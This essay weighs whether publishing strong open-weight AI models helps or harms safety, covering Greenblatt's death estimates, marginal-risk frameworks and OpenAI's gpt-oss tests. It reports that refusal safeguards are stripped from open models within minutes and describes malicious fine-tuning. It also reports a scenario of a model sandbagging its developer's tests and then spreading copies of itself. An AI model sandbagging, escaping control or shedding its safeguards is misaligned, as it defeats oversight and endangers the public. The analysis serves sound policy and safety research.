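# Are open-weight releases of strong AI models net good for safety? Weighing research benefits against cyber and biological misuse

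## What an open-weight release is and what has to be judged

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model, run it and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model through a service. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed, as are all of the most capable ("frontier") models at the end of 2026. But companies in China, the United States and France publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable. People disagree over whether they should, because the same weights can help a university lab study how models go wrong or help a criminal with an attack.

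An open-weight release discloses less than an open-source one. The developer may keep the training data and code secret, and usually does, so outsiders get the finished model without knowing what went into it. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 review, and none came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

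### What a holder of the weights can do

Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He says some companies control every dealing you have with the helper, while an open-weight model is one that "you just get to take home". The customer of a closed model can type requests and, with some developers, pay to fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) through the developer's interface. Someone who holds the weights can, without anyone's approval, run the model on private hardware, fine-tune it on any data, edit the weights directly and pass copies to others.

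Developers of closed models use several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, monitor for misuse and ban accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these measures still work once the weights are public. Filters and monitoring run outside the model, so users can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. Licence terms also still apply after release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, requires firms that earn more than $20 million a year and sell its newest model as a service to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such a term binds businesses but won't deter a ransomware gang.

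Removing a model's refusals is quick and easy. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, did this to models from both companies in May 2026. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) identifies the models as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 and says that they then responded to prompts about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal card data. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had stripped Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Those are his own counts, but the practice is plainly common, as CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the usual label for such versions on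 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A stripped model will answer dangerous questions, but the Financial Times test did not measure how much its answers would help someone trying to build a weapon, which depends on the information it can supply.

The Irish Times notes that skilled groups have also used prompts to get past the safeguards of the most advanced closed models. The developer of a closed model can then fix the vulnerability and close the account, so the next person has to find a new method. With an open model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and upload the modified version for anyone to download, regardless of skill.

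Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this safeguard is more likely to last than others. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced what models know about topics relevant to biological weapons. It seems to hold up best when the developer removes the data of a whole technical domain, and removing toxic text or data on a narrow scientific niche does much less. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power that trained the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective when they tried it on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A determined user can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can realistically aim only to make that laborious.

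Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, it removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and exercises. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. No outside group has confirmed either number. If they are accurate, the reduction is modest, which is roughly what one would expect in a field where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

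### No recall, and no view of how people use it

An open-weight release differs from every other way of offering a model in two respects, and most of the disagreement about releases stems from these differences.

A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published a few months later and which came to be downloaded over 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. A company that holds weights back, by contrast, can still publish them later.

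No one can monitor all use of an open model from one place. When people used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, Anthropic noticed because every request ran through its system. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A user who runs an open model at home leaves no such record. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, observes that most thinking about AI policy assumes there are a few companies on whose platforms someone can intervene, and that this assumption fails for a strong open model. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest here, but the point does not depend on it. The lack of monitoring also makes harm harder to study, because a small number of known attacks may mean that few people attempt them or only that nobody is in a position to see them.

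Size limits both properties somewhat. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes such a model as open but not runnable by most who hold it. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top on a common capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Most people therefore use the largest open models through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers if it wants to. Someone with bad intentions can pick a host that doesn't, rent the chips, or settle for a smaller model. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research organisation's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run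 on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

The strongest open models come almost entirely from China. A September 2026 review by the analyst firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), names only a few exceptions, such as Inkling from Thinking Machines and Nemotron from Nvidia, both American. The Chinese models include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the French company Mistral published those of Large 4 the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

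Whether open-weight models match the frontier depends a lot on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October so that 60% of it uses test sets or answers that developers cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on the new version.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5, overall | 46 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
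| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks in a computer terminal | 67% | lower; K3.1 Pro leads |
| CritPt v2, hard research physics | 45% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HLE-Diamond, expert questions | 37% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 overall, below Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36 and is far from Anthropic's best model. The best open model trailed the leader by 12 points, up from 3 under the previous version of the index. Some open developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, but the wider gap doesn't prove it, because Artificial Analysis changed both the tasks and their secrecy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, which would put K3.1 Pro 19 points behind.

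Ordinary users would hardly guess that the gap is so large. On Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the leading closed model there at 1527 points in the last full week of November and Kimi K3 at 1488, in 22nd place. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that the leader wins about 56 of every 100 votes between the two.

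The more useful measure for judging risk is the lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open model reaching it. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, defenders have roughly that long before a model with removable safeguards can do it too. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it estimated that open models had trailed by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For instance, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These estimates are quite uncertain, and Epoch's range for K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

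Newer estimates of the lag fall around the same value. In September, a Mozilla review estimated 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla favours open models, and its technology chief has called the review partly advocacy. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Clark reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

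The main reason to doubt the four-month figure is again the difference between public and private tests. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because people often run private tests of Chinese models through third-party hosts, some of which serve degraded versions. Four months is still the best single estimate of the lag in general capability, but any conclusion that would change if the true lag were nine months is unreliable.

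### Three meanings of "net good"

Judging a release has to start with whether the world would be better if the developer published a particular model's weights on a particular date than if it did not. People who argue about releases often mean different things by "better".

"Net good" may mean better for people alive now. The harms are then the deaths and financial losses that misuse causes over the next few years, and the benefits are practical ones such as cheaper tools, software that firms can adapt to their own needs, and better defence against attacks. For example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work as a suspected attack.

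"Good for safety" may instead mean better odds that humanity survives the arrival of AI far more powerful than today's. The danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. By this measure, a release that led to deaths could still count as good if it made a later catastrophe less likely, and one that harmed nobody could count as bad if it sped up a race toward systems that nobody can control.

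In the narrowest sense, a release is good for safety if it helps safety research. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let independent researchers study the internals of a near-frontier model, which they could not otherwise have done. But safety research is valuable because of the harm it prevents. A release might help safety research a great deal but help capabilities research more, which would benefit the safety field while making human survival less likely. So an argument that a release is net good because it helps safety researchers must also show that their research reduces risk by more than the release adds.

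Whichever meaning a judge picks, the answer rests on estimates of the following:

1. The marginal risk, which is the harm that the release adds to what would have happened without it. This depends on what else a misuser could already get hold of.
2. The expected harm from biological misuse: how many people would try, and how much further the model would take them than books, search engines and other models do (its uplift).
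3. The expected harm from cyber misuse, after subtracting whatever defenders gain from the same model.
4. The gain to safety research, counting only work that researchers could not do through structured access, an arrangement in which a developer lets vetted outsiders into a closed model without publishing it.
5. The other long-run effects, including public awareness of what AI can do, the pace of competition between developers, and how hard it becomes to slow down later.

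A developer deciding about one model could act on these five. A campaigner or a government also needs to know whether its opposition would change what gets published. That is far from obvious, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies.

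## The argument that long-run effects outweigh present misuse

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes the most explicit case for accepting deaths now to improve the odds of avoiding a catastrophe later. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that about 100,000 people a year would die in expectation if companies published the weights of models that can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons. He thought publishing them would probably still do more good than harm, because by his estimates deaths from uncontrolled AI far outweigh deaths from misuse.

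Greenblatt wrote shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked similar, since both outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered the best public test at the time. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could help amateurs this much if someone drew out its full abilities.

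All of those models were closed, so Greenblatt was writing about a decision that open developers would soon face. Open models lag closed ones by about four months, and they overtook o3 in general capability well before the end of 2026. Open developers now face that decision, although their models may still trail o3 in biology, particularly where a developer has filtered the training data.

### The premises

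The argument has four premises:

1. Most of the deaths to expect from AI will come from later systems that can do all human intellectual work, chiefly through loss of control.
2. Open-weight models lower that later risk, because they help safety researchers outside AI companies and make society more aware of what AI can do.
3. Open-weight models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.
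4. The reduction in later risk is worth more than those deaths.

"In expectation" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year could mean no deaths in nearly every year and tens of millions in a very rare one.

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, through takeover and other causes. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times his estimate of yearly deaths from misuse. Even a slight reduction in the later risk could therefore outweigh the deaths from misuse. Someone who thinks takeover very unlikely will find this argument much weaker.

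### How open weights are supposed to reduce later risk

Greenblatt expects open models to help outside researchers in several ways. Researchers can fine-tune an open model however they like, for example to plant a hidden fault and see whether a safety test detects it. They can use a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. They can also study how the model reaches an answer by reading its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text.

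Other researchers can use the same access to make AI more capable, and Greenblatt thinks this effect is probably bad. He believes safety research benefits somewhat more from open weights than other AI research does, but he doesn't argue for this. More speculatively, he says free models could take revenue from the biggest AI companies, which would reduce investment in them and slow progress. He doesn't quantify any of these effects.

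Greenblatt says even less about public awareness. He expects that if more people understand what AI can do, they will take the danger of takeover more seriously, along with other dangers, such as a small group using AI to carry out a coup. This is plausible, but millions of people already see what AI can do by using closed models. Open weights would have to add to that awareness, perhaps through independent testing or alarming incidents, and he doesn't explain how they would.

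### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a very lethal pandemic. He uses COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, as his reference and thinks open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

Those inputs don't quite produce his total. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 takes either a higher probability or a deadlier average pandemic:

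| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Average deaths in such a pandemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.15% | 30 million | 45,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 |
| 0.15% | 67 million | about 100,000 |

A higher average death toll fits Greenblatt's text better, because he stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the expected total. Suppose the added chance of a pandemic is 0.15% a year, and that 90% of these pandemics kill 30 million people and 10% kill 400 million. The expected toll is then just over 100,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have done in the United States, which would make the tail even heavier.

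The gap between 30,000 and 100,000 is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends a lot on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. He believes relevant experts would give a similar number, but he doesn't show a derivation, so the figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement. When Vasco Grilo asked for a derivation in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, Greenblatt replied that more formal models based on expert surveys existed but that he thought they were not yet public.

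Grilo compared Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year with the historical record. He calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population per year between 1900 and 2023. At the 2025 population, that rate would mean 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's 100,000 would add 4.24%. Grilo said he had little idea whether that was too low or too high. The comparison shows that the estimate isn't outlandish, although the average includes the 1918 influenza and decades of much poorer medicine.

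The 100,000 deaths are also the difference between a world where models with this capability are available as open weights and one where no such models are open and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A single release would account for fewer of those deaths if other open models already offered the same help, though it would add less to research too. Keeping weights private saves fewer lives if closed models will give the same help. Greenblatt pointed out that companies were offering o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards of this kind, and he wasn't sure that the filters in use on other models were good enough.

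Greenblatt expects the toll to grow as models improve, first because amateurs would succeed more often and later because models would help design new weapons. It would also grow as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge spreads. Better defences, above all stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order, would reduce it.

### Ordinary benefits do not cover the cost

Greenblatt doesn't think the practical usefulness of open models justifies these deaths. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which gives an expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service, and he is sceptical that it would.

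Only the benefit that openness adds is relevant, because customers of a closed model already get most of its value. A commenter under the version on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, objected that the internet and encryption also help terrorists, and that the public was lucky the US government failed in its attempt to restrict encryption. The analogy is a fair argument against banning a technology because criminals can use it. But it mostly compares having a technology with not having it, while under Greenblatt's alternative people could still use the model through a service.

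So in his view, a release at this level would be bad if judged only by people's welfare over the next few years. The case for tolerating it depends entirely on the later risk.

### The comparison Greenblatt leaves unquantified

He never estimates how much open weights reduce the risk of takeover. He says a full justification would depend on "tricky quantitative questions" about the value of the extra safety research and of broader awareness, but he thinks the benefit probably outweighs the deaths because the later risks are so large.

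The large risks from later AI favor open weights only if releasing them reduces those risks. If open weights reduced expected deaths from later AI by a thousandth, they would save 1.6 million lives, as many as Greenblatt predicts misuse would take in 16 years. But if they sped up capabilities more than safety and increased those deaths by a thousandth, 1.6 million people would die in addition to the victims of misuse. Someone who shares Greenblatt's 30% estimate but isn't confident that open weights help on balance therefore has no reason to accept his conclusion.

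His confidence in the direction of the effect comes from his judgement about how AI research works. That is a reasonable basis for an opinion, and he is open about it. But his argument requires the effect to outweigh 100,000 deaths a year, which is a lot to expect when nobody has measured it.

### What he does not claim

Greenblatt does not call for companies to release such models, and he tells readers not to take the post as an endorsement. He describes release as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and thinks people who care about that risk have better things to campaign for. He doesn't think they should campaign against these releases either, partly because the fight would hurt them politically.

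He also thinks that a company would be acting unilaterally and aggressively if it published a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous. He would make an exception if an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly. This is consistent with his view that release is probably net positive, because whether an action has good consequences on average is a separate question from who may take it. The company would be exposing the whole world to a risk of death based on its own guess about the benefits, and it would have commercial reasons to guess high.

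He thinks even a company that intends to publish should test its models properly for this danger and make serious efforts to reduce it, and that failing to do so would be unacceptable.

The conclusion also depends on conditions that may change:

- If AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower.
- If governments and companies could be relied on to handle the later risks reasonably well, paying this cost probably wouldn't make sense. Greenblatt thinks that would take far more effort and competence than they show today.
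- If a release revealed important new training methods or model designs that leading competitors did not already know, he would count it as bad.
- Once models could significantly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help, he expects open release to do net harm.

A company could meet the condition about researcher access within months. The argument is therefore partly a criticism of how closed developers treat outside researchers, and those developers could weaken the case for open weights without any new law.

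### The estimate leaves out cyber attacks

Greenblatt's post deals with CBRN weapons. His estimated death toll comes from biological misuse, and he gives no estimate for hacking. That omission matters more now than it did in mid-2025, because developers test whether their current models can find and exploit software flaws unaided. Anyone applying his argument to a current model must also count the net cyber harm.

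The biological estimate doesn't indicate the size of that entry. Most of it comes from an event that might not occur for centuries, while criminals attack computer systems every day and mostly cause financial losses. A model could also be dangerous in one field and not in the other. For example, Moonshot's filtering of cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro is not evidence of how capable the model is in virology.

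### How he applied the argument to gpt-oss

Two months after the post, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. Before the release, the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, a procedure that *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. It trained the model on hacking exercises and on tasks related to creating biological threats, giving it access to a web browser for the biological tasks.

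*OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (Mowshowitz, 2025), by a blogger who regularly reviews AI news, reports that OpenAI also rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it on biological data from human experts. OpenAI concluded that the model still did not reach "High", the company's threshold for serious biological or cyber risk. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss without any such training. Mowshowitz was less sure about this and thought one result showed a potentially substantial jump.

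According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biological testing. Greenblatt thought the model carried real risks and that there was about a 25% chance people would later judge it to have been "High". He still thought releasing it made the world safer on net.

This was an easier case than the one in his post. Gpt-oss was probably below the level that worried OpenAI, and criminals could already download models almost as useful to them, so the release added far fewer than 100,000 expected deaths a year. He applied the reasoning to a real model, but he might not reach the same verdict on one well above that level.

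### Objections to the research benefit and the death toll

One LessWrong commenter disputed the premise that open weights help safety research, saying that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release only small models and keep most of the research benefit.

Others disputed the death toll, in both directions. One commenter cited a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier invited people to invent terrorist plots that would do great damage with few resources. Entrants had plenty of ideas, but terrorists don't carry out such attacks, so perhaps hardly anyone wants to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of such people lowers the risk substantially. But he found it hard to be confident that there wouldn't be a few slightly competent attempts, and he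 thought a few would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. His caution is reasonable, because an added risk of 0.1% to 0.33% a year means one extra pandemic every 300 to 1,000 years, and we can't rule that out from a history with almost no serious attempts. Another commenter thought 0.1% seemed too low.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also decides against campaigning for a ban, but without claiming that open models help safety research. His essay isn't a reply to Greenblatt, but it conflicts with the idea of a toll that continues year after year. Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He predicts that governments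 would then panic and ban open models long before anyone could wipe out a town.

We can learn little from a median of zero when the estimate depends on one extreme event. Also, a ban would stop new releases but leave every existing copy in circulation, so Alexander's reasoning works only if the models already public when the ban takes effect are still fairly harmless. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. But he thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments early enough.

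### Objections to the long-run benefit

Greenblatt's argument is most vulnerable to the objection that open weights make the later catastrophe more likely. If that were true, the long-run effects and the present misuse would both count against release.

One LessWrong commenter suggested that COVID-19 had left society "dumber and more reactive", and wondered whether a surge of bioterrorism would damage human judgement just when the world needed it to handle powerful AI. Alexander's view of politics suggests the opposite, since he thinks people ignore approaching threats but respond strongly once one has struck. The pandemic is weak evidence for either prediction about AI policy, but the commenter has identified a gap in Greenblatt's argument. Greenblatt counts the victims of a pandemic and its economic damage, but leaves out its effect on the institutions that have to manage AI afterwards.

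The same commenter argued that publishing weights gives more actors near-frontier capabilities. North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch, but it might be able to fine-tune one at scale for weapons work and other purposes. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Greenblatt that open models have been very valuable for safety research, especially for studying model internals. The post also says that people easily become too afraid of terrorists, and that a more central risk is that a state such as North Korea could become able to kill billions. Greenblatt's estimate depends on the number of competent bioterrorists, so it would miss most of the harm from a government with laboratories and trained staff.

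Another objection is that developers may not know what they are publishing, because an AI model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. A commenter considered this the main way open release at 2025 capability levels could lead to extinction. A dangerous model would sandbag in its developer's tests, the developer would publish it, and it would then spread copies of itself beyond anyone's control. Greenblatt accepts that release becomes harmful once models can survive on their own, and that developers may underestimate capabilities. His rule is therefore only as reliable as the tests of whether a model can survive on its own.

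Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had made a huge mistake by releasing gpt-oss, even ignoring malicious use, because it would help Chinese companies catch up. They could train their own models on its output (distillation) and infer parts of OpenAI's training methods from its reasoning steps, which it shows in full. American politicians might then take the narrower gap as proof that chip export restrictions had failed. A closer race would leave every developer less time for safety work, which could cancel out the safety benefits of outside research on the weights.

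He presented this as a forecast and said he would love to be wrong. Epoch AI's later estimates show no sign that the lag is shrinking, but they can't show how large it would have been if OpenAI had not released gpt-oss's weights.

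## Marginal risk and what a release should be compared with

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, we first have to choose a baseline, which is what would happen without the release. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, applies only to the baseline he chose. A developer whose rivals have already published similar models could accept all his reasoning about bioterrorists and still conclude that its own release would cause very few additional deaths.

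The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Suppose a small group wants to carry out an attack that requires expert knowledge, and a new open model would give it a 5% chance of success.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, for attackers or defenders | 2% | 3 points |
| Web search only, while others have AI | 1% | 4 points |
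| The best existing open model | 3% | 2 points |
| A closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail | 4% | 1 point |
| A rival's equal open model, due in three months | 5% from then on | nothing after three months |

The group does better in a world without AI than with web search alone, because in that world its targets can't use AI to defend themselves.

A single release should be compared with whatever the group would otherwise use, which is normally the most helpful thing it can get. Here that is the closed model, so the release adds 1 point. If the closed model's developer later fixes the weakness, the group has to fall back on the existing open model, and the new release then adds 2 points. Existing open models are a firmer baseline because nobody can withdraw them.

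Other decisions need other baselines. A government considering a rule for all future open releases should compare a future with the rule to one without it. Someone deciding how strictly DNA synthesis companies should screen orders needs to know the total risk, including what earlier models have added. Comparing a new model only with its newest competitor would mislead them.

### The marginal-risk framework

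The current approach comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which proposed measuring how much open models add to the risk of intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Most of its 25 authors came from universities and nonprofits, but some worked at companies with a stake in open release, including Meta and Hugging Face.

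They adapted their method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to stop it. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
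6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. Researchers had often disagreed because they were answering different parts of the question. For example, one might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another points out that the same information is on the internet.

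The method can also count against open release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, run them on a phone and ignore any safeguards. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They reached that conclusion in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it can't simply be applied to current models.

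Kapoor and colleagues said their framework was not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added benefits against the added risk and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover, which they called speculative, so the framework covers only the misuse side of an argument like Greenblatt's.

Many developers have since adopted the idea, though not always for the same purpose. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of thirteen AI organisations for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit. At least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.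 Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know that the first model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. These conditions are doubtful for open models. A release by a famous company may reach people who have never heard of an equally capable model from a smaller company. A model that runs on a single chip is also more useful to an amateur than one that needs 64 chips, even if both get the same scores.

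### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

The best-documented use of marginal risk is OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had usually estimated the danger of an open model by how often it refused unsafe requests. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* points out that this tests only the model as published, while a determined attacker would alter it first. OpenAI therefore used malicious fine-tuning to estimate the danger of gpt-oss.

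The researchers imagined an attacker who knew machine learning well and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without much loss of general ability.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. One was whether attackers could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI was therefore comparing the model with other open models as well as with a fixed limit.

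OpenAI's closed-model comparison in biology was a helpful-only version of o3, which it had judged to be below High. This version represented the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The open-model comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all without malicious training.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
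|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, the know-how that papers leave out | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | worse | clearly better |
| Four outside tests, on average | similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |

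The outside tests came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. The altered model beat the expert score on the long written answers but was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

Training for hacking achieved very little. OpenAI trained the model on 264 practice challenges, in which it had to find hidden text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The altered model may have improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, which extra training in hacking did not fix.

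OpenAI placed the altered model below High in both fields and judged that the release might add slightly, but not significantly, to what open models could do in biology. The company says these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

This was a much better test than counting refusals. It was also cautious in one respect, because OpenAI trained only its own model for harm. The competing open models would probably have scored higher after the same training, which would make the difference between them and gpt-oss smaller than the table suggests.

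The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. The public could not use the helpful-only version of o3, so a score below it doesn't show that attackers already had equally good help. This mattered less in mid-2025 because, according to Greenblatt, OpenAI then offered o3 without strong safeguards against biological misuse. It would be a serious flaw in a comparison with a closed model that had good filters. The altered gpt-oss also did about as well as o3 on the outside tests, so the claim that it was weaker rests mostly on OpenAI's own tests.

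A small difference between models is also weak evidence of how dangerous they all are. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the tacit-knowledge test. Another model at that level adds little to what is already available, but all of them may be too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's fixed High threshold was meant to detect this problem, which a comparison with competitors would miss.

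### Small increases add up

OpenAI's researchers warned that a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any single release causing a clear jump. If each release raised the total risk by 5% over the previous level, ten releases would raise it by about 63%.

| Releases | Increase over the previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
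| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

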